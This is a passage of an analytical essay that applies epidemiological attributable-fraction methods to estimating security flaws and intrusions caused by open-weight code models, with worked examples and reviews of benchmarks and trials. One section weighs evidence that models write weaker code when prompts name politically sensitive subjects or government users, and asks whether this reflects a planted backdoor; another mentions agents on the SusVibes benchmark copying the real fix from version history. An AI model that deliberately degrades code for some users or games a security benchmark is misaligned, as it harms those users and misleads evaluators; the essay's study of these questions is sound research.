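Both formulas compare the present with a world in which nobody uses the model. A policy is more likely to move people from one tool to another. The potential impact fraction, which Benichou calls the generalized impact fraction, measures the proportional fall in cases when the pattern of exposure changes:

potential impact fraction = (Σ pᵢRRᵢ − Σ pᵢ′RRᵢ) / Σ pᵢRRᵢ

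Here pᵢ is the share of code now written in way i, pᵢ′ is that share after the change, and Σ sums over all the ways of writing code. Suppose developers write 70% of code by hand, 20% with closed models and 10% with open-weight ones, with relative risks of 1, 1.2 and 1.3. If hand-written code has one flaw per ten components, 1,000 components contain the following numbers of flaws.

| Way of writing | Relative risk | Flaws now | Open-model users move to closed models | Open-model users write by hand |
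|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1.0 | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Closed model | 1.2 | 24 | 36 | 24 |
| Open-weight model | 1.3 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 107 | 106 | 104 |

Moving open-model users to closed models would avert 1 flaw in 107, or about 0.9%, while moving them to writing code by hand would avert 3 in 107, or about 2.8%. The estimates differ threefold only because the comparators differ. An analyst who grouped hand-writing and closed models as "unexposed" would get 2.4%, which assumes that open-model users would split between the two in the present proportions. That assumption may be a sensible forecast, but the analyst should make it deliberately.

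The calculation assumes that the volume of code stays fixed. If developers without the open-weight model could write only half as many components by hand, those components would contain 5 flaws instead of 10, and the total would fall to 99. The change would then avert 7.5% of flaws instead of 2.8%. Part of this reduction comes from software that nobody would write, and its users would lose whatever value it had for them. A complete estimate therefore needs both the flaws per component and the number of components for each tool.

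Benichou lists three conditions for reading an attributable fraction as the share of cases that removing the exposure would prevent. The estimate must be unbiased, the exposure must cause the cases, and removing it must leave other risk factors unchanged. The last condition is hard to meet in software, because a developer who loses access to a model may also change programming language or copy more code from the web. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* shows why causation is needed by pointing out that a purely statistical definition could attribute heart disease to visits to the doctor. Similarly, an analyst could wrongly blame security reviews for vulnerabilities, since reviewers find more of them in the code they examine.

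### Extra intrusions and earlier intrusions

A release can also change when an intrusion happens. Greenland and Robins (1988) showed in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* that epidemiologists had used one name for different quantities because they neglected timing.

Suppose attackers break into 100 firms in the year after a release. The release had no effect on 70 of these intrusions. It brought another 20 forward from later in the same year. The remaining 10 would not have happened that year without it.

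Suppose 100 cases occur in a period. Without the exposure, 10 of them would not have occurred in that period, and another 20 would have occurred later in it. The excess fraction is the share of cases that would not have occurred in the period without the exposure, which is 10/100, or 10%. The etiologic fraction is the share that the exposure helped cause, including cases it only brought forward, which is (20 + 10)/100, or 30%.

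If 100 intrusions occurred in a year with the release and 90 would have occurred in the same year without it, the excess fraction is 10%. But the release could have made any number of the other 90 happen earlier, from none to all of them. The etiologic fraction, which includes those earlier intrusions, could therefore be anything from 10% to 100%, and collecting more counts of the same kind would not narrow the range.

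Greenland and Robins give the example of soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, compared with 18 who would have developed it without the exposure. If the radiation caused new mutations in six men and had no effect on the rest, the excess fraction and the etiologic fraction are both 25%. But if it made every leukaemia arrive five years early, it contributed to all 24 cases and the etiologic fraction is 100%. Deciding between the two accounts requires biological knowledge. Robins and Greenland (1989), in *Estimability and estimation of excess and etiologic fractions*, find that ordinary good study design is enough to estimate the excess fraction. Estimating the etiologic fraction usually requires specific assumptions that the data cannot test, although comparing how long exposed and unexposed people stay free of disease gives upper and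 lower bounds.

The distinction matters most when a release mainly brings attacks forward, for example because a rival would have published an equivalent model three months later. Suppose that without the release, attackers would break into ten firms a month from April through the following March. With the release, they start in January and break into the same 120 firms, each three months earlier.

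| Counting from January to the end of | Intrusions with the release | Intrusions without it | Excess fraction | Etiologic fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 30 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| December | 120 | 90 | 25% | 100% |
| The following March | 120 | 120 | 0% | 100% |

An advocate of restrictions could quote the March figure, an opponent could quote the figure for the following March, and both counts would be correct. The etiologic fraction does not depend on the closing date, but it ignores how much sooner the exposure made the cases occur. Greenland and Robins illustrate this with a soldier killed by machine-gun fire ten seconds before a shell hits his trench. The gun caused his death, and the etiologic fraction counts it in full whether he would otherwise have lived ten more seconds or seventy more years.

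When timing matters, Greenland and Robins suggest measuring the time lost, as epidemiologists do with years of life lost. Here it is 120 firms times three months, or 360 firm-months. An analyst with a good comparison group can estimate the average time lost without knowing which intrusions the release affected. How much those months matter depends on what the victims would have done with them. A firm that loses the same money in January instead of April is only slightly worse off. But if it would have installed the fix in February, the release caused an intrusion that the fix would have prevented.

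Risks and rates are also easy to confuse. A risk is the share of firms that suffer an intrusion by a given date, while a rate is the number of intrusions per firm-month among firms that have not yet had one. Greenland and Robins give an example in which an exposure halves everyone's time to death. The etiologic fraction is 100%, but the death rate doubles, so a calculation from rates gives 50%. The excess fraction is 27% when measured at the average lifetime of the unexposed. An analyst who reports "the attributable fraction" of intrusions should specify which of these it is.

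### Whether a model caused one particular incident

Insurers, courts and victims may want to know whether a model caused one incident. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity (PN) as the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the exposure, given that both occurred. If there is no confounding and the exposure raises the risk from r₀ to r₁, then

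1 − 1/RR ≤ PN ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − r₀)/r₁

Suppose 30 of 1,000 components are vulnerable when developers use a model, and 20 would be vulnerable if the developers wrote the same components by hand. The relative risk is 1.5, so the probability that the model was necessary for a given vulnerability is between one third and 1.

The range is wide because the totals don't show whether the same components fail both times. The 20 that would fail if written by hand might also fail with the model, and 10 more might fail because of it. The model would then be necessary for 10 of the 30 failures. Or the model might prevent all 20 of the programmers' mistakes and make 30 of its own in other components, which would make it necessary for all 30 failures. Monotonicity, the assumption that an exposure never prevents a case, rules out the second possibility and makes the probability exactly 1 − 1/RR.

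Monotonicity is plausible for asbestos but doubtful for code models, which can avoid a database mistake that the programmer would have made and introduce a memory error that the programmer would not. Without monotonicity, 1 − 1/RR is only a lower bound on the probability of causation. A model can therefore cause many of the flaws in its code while hardly changing their total number. This is a good reason to keep the probability that a model caused one incident separate from the effect of a policy.

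Combining a trial with records of what people choose voluntarily can narrow the range for the probability that an exposure caused a given harm. In an example contrived by Tian and Pearl, a drug raises deaths in a trial from 14 to 16 per 1,000. Outside the trial, 1,000 people choose the drug and 2 die, while 1,000 decline it and 28 die. The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if nobody had taken the drug. Those who declined it already account for all 28, so the drug must have caused both deaths among the users. The trial's relative risk alone would have suggested only a 12.5% probability that the drug caused a given user's death. Similar records of voluntary use could add information to a trial that assigned tools to developers.

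*Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) extends the probability of necessity to outcomes that vary by degree, such as the size of a loss, and finds that data generally give only a range for it. That range can be much narrower if we assume that outcomes with and without the exposure tend to rise together. For intrusions, the assumption would mean that the firms that lose most with the release would also tend to have lost most without it.

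Some American courts have turned the formula into a rule, using reasoning described in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011). A civil claimant has to show that causation is more likely than not, and if the relative risk exceeds 2.0, more than half of the exposed cases would not have occurred without the exposure. According to the guide, this reasoning holds only if the study found a genuine causal effect and the claimant resembles the people in it. A relative risk measured on short Python exercises would therefore be weak evidence about a vulnerability in a C library.

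Under those conditions a relative risk above two supports the claimant, but it is a mistake to treat a lower one as proof against causation. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* notes that courts count something as a cause if the event would otherwise have happened later or not at all. The legal probability of causation is therefore the etiologic fraction among exposed cases, and the relative risk gives only a lower bound on it. Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, concludes that a relative risk below two doesn't by itself settle whether causation is more likely than not.

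The rule can be far off, as in the example of the 100 intrusions. Suppose attackers used the model in 50 of them, including all 30 that it affected. Without the release, 40 of those 50 would still have happened during the year, so the relative risk is 50/40, or 1.25, and the rule gives a probability of 20%. But the model helped cause 30 of the 50, so the probability in the legal sense is 60%. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, describes equating the two as one of the most common errors among expert witnesses and says the error has entered both precedents and legislation.

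Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a post on a legal blog, disputes the objection about timing, replying that epidemiologists can calculate relative risks for specific periods after first exposure. This only partly solves the problem. In the example of the 120 firms, calculating risks by period would show the surge from January to March. From April to December, however, there are 90 intrusions with or without the release, so the relative risk is 1 even though the release brought forward every one of them.

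### Causes that overlap and causes that replace each other

Attributable fractions for different causes need not add up to 100%. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe a sufficient cause as a set of component causes that produce the outcome together. Suppose 10 of 100 intrusions required both a flaw that a closed model had written into the victim's software and an exploit that an open-weight model wrote for the attacker. Removing either model would prevent all 10, so each has an excess fraction of 10%, although together they account for only 10 intrusions. If all 100 intrusions were like this, the two fractions would sum to 200%.

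Attributable fractions can sum to well over 100% even when neither exposure is necessary for the disease. Benichou gives an example in which two exposures each multiply the risk of a disease by nine. A quarter of the population has both exposures, a quarter has neither, and a quarter has each one alone. The attributable fraction is 80% for each exposure and 96% for the two together. The separate fractions sum to 160% because both count cases among people who have both exposures.

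Analysts who need a total can calculate the joint fraction directly. *Quantifying the fatal and non-fatal burden of disease*, a study of poor growth in children, combines separate fractions by multiplying the shares of cases that would remain after removing each exposure. In Benichou's example this gives 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%, which is correct because the exposures are independent and their effects multiply. Another method removes the exposures one at a time, attributing 80% of cases to the first and the remaining 16% to the second. Averaging over both orders gives each 48%. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but removing either exposure alone would prevent 80% of cases, not 48%.

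When one model can replace another, the developers of both can each report a marginal harm of zero. Suppose 12 of 100 intrusions need an open-weight model, and either of two equivalent models will do. Withdrawing one model prevents none of the intrusions because attackers switch to the other, so the excess fraction is 0% for each. Withdrawing both prevents all 12. Averaging each model's effect over the two possible orders of removal would assign 6% to each, even though neither developer could have prevented any intrusion by withholding its model alone.

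If an attacker would have needed an afternoon to switch to the other model, the model he used brought the intrusion forward by an afternoon. That intrusion counts fully towards the etiologic fraction but not at all towards the year's excess fraction. For interchangeable models, the informative figure is the excess fraction of the whole group, reported with the time that switching would take.

### Intrusions that defensive use prevents

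When an exposure lowers the risk, RR is below 1 and Levin's formula gives a negative number that is hard to interpret. Epidemiologists then use the prevented fraction, the share of potential cases that the exposure averted. If the unexposed risk is r₀ and a share p of the population is exposed, the risk falls from r₀ to r₀ × [1 − p(1 − RR)], so

prevented fraction = p(1 − RR)

Suppose 400 of 1,000 firms use an open-weight model to search their own code for flaws. Attackers break into 24 of these firms (6%) and 60 of the other 600 (10%). The relative risk is 0.6, and without the model there would have been 100 intrusions instead of 84. The prevented fraction is 16%, which is the share of firms using the model (0.4) times the reduction in their risk (0.4). But if the same firms could have used a closed model that reduced their risk to 7%, there would have been 88 intrusions without the open-weight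 model, and its prevented fraction would be 4/88, or 4.5%.

A release that helps defenders may also help attackers, but an analyst can't subtract the prevented fraction from the excess fraction to get net harm. The prevented fraction is a share of the intrusions that would have happened without the release, while the excess fraction is a share of those that did happen. The analyst first has to convert both to numbers of intrusions or, better still, amounts of loss. Greenland and Robins also separate cases that an exposure prevents within the period from those it merely delays, and again ordinary counts show only the number prevented.

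### Where the analogy with disease breaks down

Unlike carcinogens, attackers react to defences. Suppose the criminals in the 1,000-firm example have time for only 84 intrusions a year. When 400 firms become harder to enter, the criminals spend more of their time on the other 600. The records would still show intrusions at 6% of the protected firms and 10% of the others, but the total would have been 84 without the model too, so the true prevented fraction would be zero instead of 16%. The protected firms gain at the expense of the others, and comparing the two groups makes the harm to the others look like further evidence of the model's benefit.

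Relative risks also depend on circumstances that can change quickly. Greenland and Robins cite phenylketonuria, a genetic condition that causes severe disability only when the diet contains enough of one amino acid. Where everyone's diet is low in it, the share of disability due to the gene approaches zero. Similarly, a model that writes exploits for published flaws adds few intrusions where firms install fixes at once. Tian and Pearl warn that their bounds assume a stable process, an assumption less justified in an economy, where people respond to one another, than in medicine. When attackers adapt, last year's relative risk may not hold next year. The excess fraction remains meaningful if the analyst compares two complete scenarios and lets attackers and defenders respond in both. The potential impact fraction can represent a move to other tools, but it needs new relative risks if the move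 changes how people use those tools.

Another difficulty is that one case can produce others. The standard formulas assume that one person's exposure does not affect another person's outcome, and statisticians call a breach of this assumption interference. Interference is familiar from infectious disease, and *The population attributable fraction of cases due to gatherings and groups* (Brooks-Pollock, Read and colleagues, 2021) applied the attributable fraction to COVID-19. In software, one attacker may use a model to write an exploit and then publish it. Hundreds of others, most of whom have never used the model, can then use the exploit to break into firms. If users and non-users of the model succeed equally often with the published exploit, the relative risk is 1 and both population formulas give zero, even though the model may have made all of those intrusions possible.

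Comparing users with non-users therefore fails under interference, but comparing total intrusions with and without the release still works in principle. Counting exploits or campaigns instead of victims also helps. Five hundred intrusions that use one exploit provide about as much evidence on whether the model mattered as a single intrusion does, because all of them depend on whether someone would have written that exploit without the model. The loss should still include every victim. The probability of causation is still usable if investigators can trace an intrusion to the exploit and show that its writer needed the model, but that requires forensic evidence about one event, which a relative risk cannot replace.

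Finally, an attacker picks up a model because he already intends to attack, whereas many people exposed to a harm did not seek it. Green and colleagues describe a similar bias in early research on low-tar cigarettes. Smokers who switched to them were more careful about their health in other ways, so the cigarettes looked safer than they were. With attackers, the bias probably makes models look more harmful than they are, because the most active groups may be the quickest to adopt new tools.

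Suppose criminal groups that use a model carry out 12 intrusions a month and groups without it carry out 4. The relative risk is 3, which suggests that the model accounts for two thirds of the users' intrusions. But if the users were already carrying out 10 a month before they had the model, and nothing else changed, a better estimate of the relative risk is 1.2, and the share falls to one sixth. The case-based formula still works with 1.2, but Levin's formula would again give the wrong answer because the users were already carrying out more intrusions than the other groups.

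Adjusting for intent and skill is difficult because criminals seldom leave a record of either. Randomly assigning volunteers to use a model removes self-selection and can measure how much better they perform a task with it. Such a trial cannot show how many criminals would use the model or whom they would attack, so its relative risk describes ability rather than the number of intrusions. The excess fraction for all intrusions can be calculated without sorting attackers by intent, but it requires a credible estimate of how many intrusions would have happened without the release.

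## Controlled tests of the code that models write

Researchers can measure the relative risk of accidental flaws in a laboratory by giving the same programming task to an open-weight model, a closed model and a person, and counting how often the answers contain a flaw. To estimate the marginal harm of a new open-weight model, they need the ratio of its flaw rate to the closed model's if its users would otherwise use a closed model, or to the human rate if they would otherwise write the code by hand. Researchers have often tested models against each other, but seldom against people.

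### How a code-security benchmark works

A code-security benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with a method of checking the answers for flaws. Each task in Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) is a single function with part of the code missing. A comment describes what the missing part should do, such as fetching a customer's record from a database, and the model writes it. Every task can be solved safely or unsafely, and the instructions include nothing about security. Veracode, which sells security-testing tools, checks the completed code with its own scanner, a program that looks for known flaws without running the code.

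The benchmark has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of flaw. The types are SQL injection, weak encryption, cross-site scripting (a web page runs an attacker's code) and log injection (an attacker writes false entries into a program's records).

A benchmark that only scans for flaws counts code that does nothing as secure. Veracode checked a small sample by hand and found such cases extremely rare. Other benchmarks also test whether the code works. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) asks models to write complete backends, the part of a web application that runs on the server. Its 392 tasks pair each of 28 applications with each of 14 programming frameworks. A set of tests checks that each program works, and the researchers then attack it with real exploits. On average, the exploits succeeded against about half of the working programs.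 A successful exploit proves that a flaw exists, but this method tends to undercount flaws because a program that withstands the exploits may still be unsafe.

Even when researchers test both function and security, which model looks safer can depend on how they report the results. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, tested three open-weight models on CWEval, which pairs every task with a functional test and a security test. On the C tasks, CodeLlama wrote working code 15% of the time and code that was both working and secure 10% of the time, so a third of its working programs were insecure. Qwen3-Coder's rates were 61.7% and 33.3%, so 46% of its working programs were insecure. CodeLlama looks safer by this measure, probably because the few tasks it could complete were the easier ones, but Qwen3-Coder produced more than three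 times as many programs that were both working and secure.

The choice of tasks affects the flaw rate even more. In Veracode's 2026 results, models passed 83% of the SQL injection tasks and 87% of the encryption tasks, but only 15% of the cross-site scripting tasks and 12% of the log injection tasks. A benchmark's average could therefore fall almost anywhere between these extremes, depending on its mix of flaw types.

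Veracode also found flaws in 35% of the answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) gave the same model programming tasks that were not chosen to elicit security mistakes. A different scanner flagged 916 issues in 16,117 answers, or fewer than six per hundred answers, and rated 99% of the issues as low severity. So "45% of AI code is vulnerable", a common summary of Veracode's findings, applies to tasks where a security mistake is always possible and does not estimate the rate in everyday code. A ratio between two models on the same tasks is more useful, although it can also change with the tasks.

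### Open-weight and closed models side by side

Veracode's October 2025 update lists 20 recent models, four of them open-weight. The table shows the share of each group's answers in which the scanner found a flaw.

| Models | Number | Lowest flaw rate | Highest flaw rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 4 | 35% (gpt-oss-120b) | 50% (two Qwen3 Coder models) | 44.5% |
| Closed | 16 | 28% (GPT-5 Mini) | 51% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 43.1% |

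The open-to-closed ratio is 44.5/43.1, or 1.03. The uncertainty is large because there are only four open-weight models. If we treat the models as samples of their kinds, an approximate 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 1.3, so the ratio does not differ clearly from one. For users who would otherwise have chosen an average closed model, a ratio of 1.03 means that about 3% of the flaws in the open-weight model's code are additional to those the closed model would have produced. At the top of the interval that share would be 23%, and at the bottom the open-weight model would produce fewer flaws than the closed one.

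The results depended more on who developed a model than on whether its weights were open. OpenAI's two open-weight models averaged 39%, the same as its eight closed ones. The two Qwen models averaged 50%, compared with 47% for the closed models from Anthropic, Google and xAI.

Averages also don't show how the effect of choosing an open-weight model depends on which model the user would otherwise have used. Choosing a Qwen model over GPT-5, which has a flaw rate of 30%, raises the rate by two thirds, while choosing the same Qwen model over Claude Opus 4.1 lowers it slightly. With 80 tasks per model, though, small differences are weak evidence. The difference between gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 is about four tasks.

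Scanner errors tend to pull such ratios towards one. Suppose 20% of one model's answers and 30% of another's are truly flawed, a ratio of 1.5. A scanner that misses a tenth of the real flaws and wrongly flags a fifth of the safe answers would report 34% and 41%, a ratio of 1.2. Veracode reduced this problem by choosing types of flaw that its scanner detects accurately. It cannot rule the problem out, because the scanner ignores the order in which statements run and so can misjudge whether a program has made its input safe before using it.

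The average pass rate barely rose the next year, from 55% in the first report to 56% in Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 11 new models, at 68%, and six scored between 50% and 53%. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 each scored 62%. Two Chinese models, Kimi-K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5, outscored several Western ones, while Alibaba's Qwen3.7-max scored lowest, at 50%. Veracode compares models by country, and Chinese developers keep the weights of some models private, so these results do not give a new open-to-closed ratio.

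Models that reason before answering passed 56% of the tasks, compared with 51% for the others. Model size and specialised training for code made almost no difference. Many open-weight models now reason before answering, so this advantage is not limited to closed models.

The ratio can also change quickly in one language and hardly at all in the others. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn't a Uniformly Safer Model* reports that OpenAI's move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol halved the flaw rate in Python, from 30% to 15%, while the overall rate fell only from 32% to 30%. An open-weight model that had matched GPT-5.5 in Python would then have twice the flaw rate of GPT-5.6 Sol in that language, even though its own rate had not changed.

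Tests of short functions also can't fully predict how securely agents will change whole projects. Endor Labs, a security company, ranks commercial agents on SusVibes, an academic benchmark of 200 tasks covering 77 types of vulnerability. In March 2026, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 62.6% for working code but only 17.3% for secure code. Some agents had searched a project's version history for the real fix, so Endor Labs added a check to detect and correct for this. Agents can do far worse on security in larger projects than the Veracode scores suggest, but a leaderboard of commercial products can't show whether open-weight models do worse still.

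### Flaws that depend on irrelevant wording

A model's flaw rate can also depend on details of the prompt that are unrelated to the task. Sternfeld and colleagues made small random changes to prompts, sometimes replacing a single character. In one case, they replaced the comma after "otherwise" with a V in instructions for unpacking an archive, and DeepSeek-Coder left out the check that stops a malicious archive from writing files outside its folder.

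Randomness in the model's answers does not explain such changes. The researchers used a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. When they ran each original prompt three times, the test results differed in only 2 of 324 cases. Most changes to a prompt had no effect, but those that had an effect made the code worse more often than better, especially for CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder.

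Because the weights were public, Sternfeld and colleagues could also train simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to predict, before a model had written anything, whether its code would both work and be secure. The classifiers were moderately successful where security depended on checking the user's input, and less so where it depended on a single choice, such as which encryption method to use. A developer could in principle use such a classifier to catch some flaws in advance.

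These results make it harder to interpret CrowdStrike's findings on DeepSeek-R1, whose flaw rate rose from 19% to 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. If arbitrary edits to a prompt tend to make the code worse, researchers should compare a prompt containing a politically sensitive phrase with prompts containing neutral phrases of similar length, as well as with an unaltered prompt.

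CrowdStrike tested 121 wordings of its prompt and collected 250 answers for each. The widely quoted increase of almost 50% comes from the wording with the largest effect, which produced 68 flawed answers (27.2%), compared with about 48 for the unaltered prompt. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large for about 3% of phrases, or three or four of the 120 altered wordings. CrowdStrike found significant effects for several phrases about the same few political subjects, which is harder to explain by chance. But the increase of almost 50% is probably too high, because it is the largest of many noisy estimates.

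*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a post by gersonkroiz on the forum LessWrong, describes a failed attempt to reproduce the result using several versions of the tasks and grading instructions. The post warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that the people repeating it had no security background. In one experiment, their grader judged 85% of the answers vulnerable even without a sensitive phrase. This high baseline leaves little room for an increase, so the failure is only weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding.

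Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* reports a larger effect. The consultancy, which works for the US government, tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. When the user appeared to work for a US government agency, three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code, with increases of 130%, 20% and 5%. Claude and the fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, did not.

The 130% figure comes from a small and selective set of answers. Booz Allen used eight coding tasks and, because of refusals, could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs. If a model refuses some tasks more often for one kind of user, the remaining answers do not allow a fair comparison between users. One model's score more than doubled while another's rose by only 5%, so the results do not show a common tendency among Chinese models, let alone among open-weight models.

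*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* tested the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and Google's closed Gemini 2.5 with prompts that described different types of user. For gpt-oss-120b, the number of flagged issues ranged from 34 to 71 depending on the type of user, with 48 for a neutral prompt. The study found no systematic pattern in either model. Code from gpt-oss-120b had more flagged issues overall than Gemini 2.5's, which is a difference in quality rather than a reaction to the user.

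A planted flaw would probably look different from most of these results. It should appear in most answers when the trigger is present, as the flaws from the tampered model in *Poison with Style* did. It should also take a form that the attacker knows how to exploit, and leave the rest of the program working so that nobody investigates. DeepSeek-R1's flaw rate rose by only 8 percentage points, and one of CrowdStrike's examples was not valid code in the requested language. These results look more like a general loss of quality. Booz Allen found no backdoors either. The model reasoning it published is about whether to refuse a sensitive request and contains no plan to weaken the code.

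Researchers could learn more by comparing versions of a model from before and after its political training, where the developer has published both. If only the later version reacts to the phrase, the training probably caused the effect, but this would not show that anyone intended it. Proof of intent would have to come from the developer's records, such as training examples that pair the phrase with deliberately flawed code. A careful saboteur could also plant a weak effect that resembles an accident, so tests of a model's output can provide evidence about intent but cannot settle the question.

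### Models compared with people

Veracode's flaw rates have no human baseline. Programmers who filled in the same 80 functions without a reminder about security would also make mistakes, and the benchmark doesn't show whether they would make more or fewer than the models.

*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee of more than 20,000 software issues. When fixing bugs, Llama 3.3, an open-weight model working alone, introduced roughly nine times more new vulnerabilities than the human developers had. But this ratio compares the model's unreviewed fixes with human fixes from real projects, where colleagues normally review a change before accepting it. Llama 3.3 is also an old model by now.

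Researchers can answer a more practical question with volunteer trials, which compare developers with and without an assistant. Biolo et al. ran a pilot study and reviewed experiments by Perry et al., Sandoval et al., Asare et al. and Serafini et al.

| Trial | Participants | Assistant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues, 2023 | 47 | OpenAI's code-davinci-002 | Less secure code on 4 of 5 tasks |
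| Sandoval and colleagues, 2023 | 58 | A code-completion model | Only marginal differences on one task in C |
| Asare and colleagues, 2024 | 25 | GitHub Copilot | More secure code on the harder of two memory problems |
| Serafini and colleagues, 2025 | 76 | ChatGPT, altered to recommend an insecure method of protecting passwords | Warnings did not overcome over-reliance |
| Biolo and colleagues, 2026 (pilot) | 8 | OpenAI's GPT-4o mini | 8 of 16 patches secure, compared with 7 of 16 by hand |

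The direction of the effect differs from trial to trial, so these studies do not support a single ratio for all programming. Perry's participants rated their solutions as more secure when they had the assistant, even though those solutions were less secure. If developers at work share this confidence, they may check a model's code less carefully than their own. Serafini's trial measured how people respond to bad advice rather than how often a model gives it.

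The 2026 study concerns patching, the repair of a known vulnerability. It focuses mainly on the "fake fix", a change that passes the visible tests but leaves the flaw open. Each participant received vulnerable Python programs from real projects and had 20 minutes to repair each one, sometimes with the assistant and sometimes without. Participants could run the visible tests as often as they liked. After each submission, the researchers ran hidden tests that attacked the same flaw in other ways.

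Participants produced no fake fixes with the assistant and two without it, although the researchers had expected more with it. Average time fell from 15.6 minutes to 13.8 with the assistant. Eight of 16 attempts failed to produce a secure patch with the assistant and nine of 16 without it, a ratio of 0.89. If we treat the attempts as independent, a rough 95% interval for this ratio is 0.46 to 1.71, so the assistant could have halved the failures or raised them by 70%. The participants were PhD students, one of whom broke the rules by using a model installed on their own computer. The full trial calls for 60 freelance developers and 30 minutes per task.

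All five trials used closed models. To compare code written with an open-weight assistant to code written by hand, an analyst would have to multiply a closed-to-human ratio from a trial by an open-to-closed ratio from a benchmark. This assumes that developers edit and check the output of both kinds of model equally well. A trial that randomly assigned developers to an open-weight model, a closed model or no model would avoid that assumption.

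### More code at the same flaw rate

The total number of flaws depends on how much code people write as well as on the flaw rate:

change in total flaws = change in amount of code × change in flaw rate

If code output doubles, total flaws also double unless the flaw rate falls, and the rate has to halve to keep the total constant. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) makes this point about its own results, since AI now writes roughly half of all committed code in organisations that have adopted it. Much of that code replaces code that people would have written anyway, so the share does not measure how much output has grown.

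Two studies from 2026 measured how much AI increases developers' output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests, or proposed code changes, doubled per developer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). The table applies the formula to each measure.

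| Measure of output | Output with AI, relative to before | Total flaws at the same flaw rate | Total flaws if the rate falls by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding activity (highest estimate) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Pull requests | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Software releases | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

An analyst could therefore report nearly three times as many flaws by counting them in drafts, but would report a rise of 30% by counting them in released products. The 30% estimate also assumes that the average release contains as much code as before, which the study's headline figures do not show.

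Review affects how many of these flaws reach users. The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) points out that Veracode tests models without human review, so it measures how often they generate flaws rather than how often firms ship them. Suppose a team writes ten flaws a month and its reviewers catch five. If output doubles but the reviewers have no more time, they may still catch only five of 20, and the number that reach users would triple from five to 15. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reverted, which suggests that the extra code was not obviously worse. But developers revert changes when they notice a problem, and a security flaw can go unnoticed for years.

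An open-weight release adds only the code that people would not have written with another tool. A lower price could lead people to write more code, and developers in the United States choose Chinese models partly for their lower cost, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. If a cheap open-weight model led its users to write 10% more code than they would have with a closed one, and the flaw ratio were 1.03, as in Veracode's data, their total flaws would rise by 13%, mostly because of the extra code. The 10% is only an illustration, because neither of the 2026 studies of output separates open-weight from closed models.

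The number of victims also need not rise in proportion to the amount of flawed software. Demirer and colleagues found that downloads did not rise to match the additional releases, so many of the new products may have few users. One flaw in a package that thousands of firms already use could do more harm than all the flaws in those products combined.

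## Published vulnerabilities traced to AI-written code

Researchers can trace a published vulnerability back through the software's history to whoever wrote the faulty lines. This can show how many AI-written flaws survive review and reach users, which laboratory tests can't. *Vibe Security Radar*, which Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab) started in May 2025, applies this method to tens of thousands of advisories. "Vibe coding" means letting an AI agent write software and accepting the result with little or no reading.

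### From an advisory to the commit behind it

Most projects keep their code in git, a program that stores each change as a commit containing the changed lines, the date, the author's name and a message. The steps described on Vibe Security Radar's method page would go as follows for the web-shop flaw.

1. The tracker loads advisories from public databases, including the one for the web shop.
2. It finds the commit that fixed the flaw, by following links in the advisory or searching the code-hosting site GitHub. Here the fix replaces the line that put a visitor's text straight into a database command.
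3. It runs "git blame", a command that shows which commit last changed each line. The faulty line comes from a commit more than eight months old.
4. It checks that older commit for signs of an AI tool, such as a bot's email address or a line in the message naming the tool as co-author.
5. If it finds a sign, a language model studies the fix and the older commit and judges whether the AI-written code introduced the vulnerability.

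The third step is the most error-prone. Git blame shows who last changed a line, so it attributes a flawed line to an agent that only re-indented it, and an agent's line to a person who later renamed a variable in it. If the flaw is a missing check, the fix may only add lines, leaving no faulty line to trace. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) tested SZZ, the standard form of this technique, on four established collections of bugs. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and wrongly blamed commits. SZZ scored 0.55 to 0.63 when the fix and the original mistake were in the same file, and 0.10 or less when they were not. Language-model agents do better. The paper's own agent beat earlier methods by at least 9 percentage points, and *AgentSZZ* (2026) reports F1 scores 15% to 27% higher than the previous best method's.

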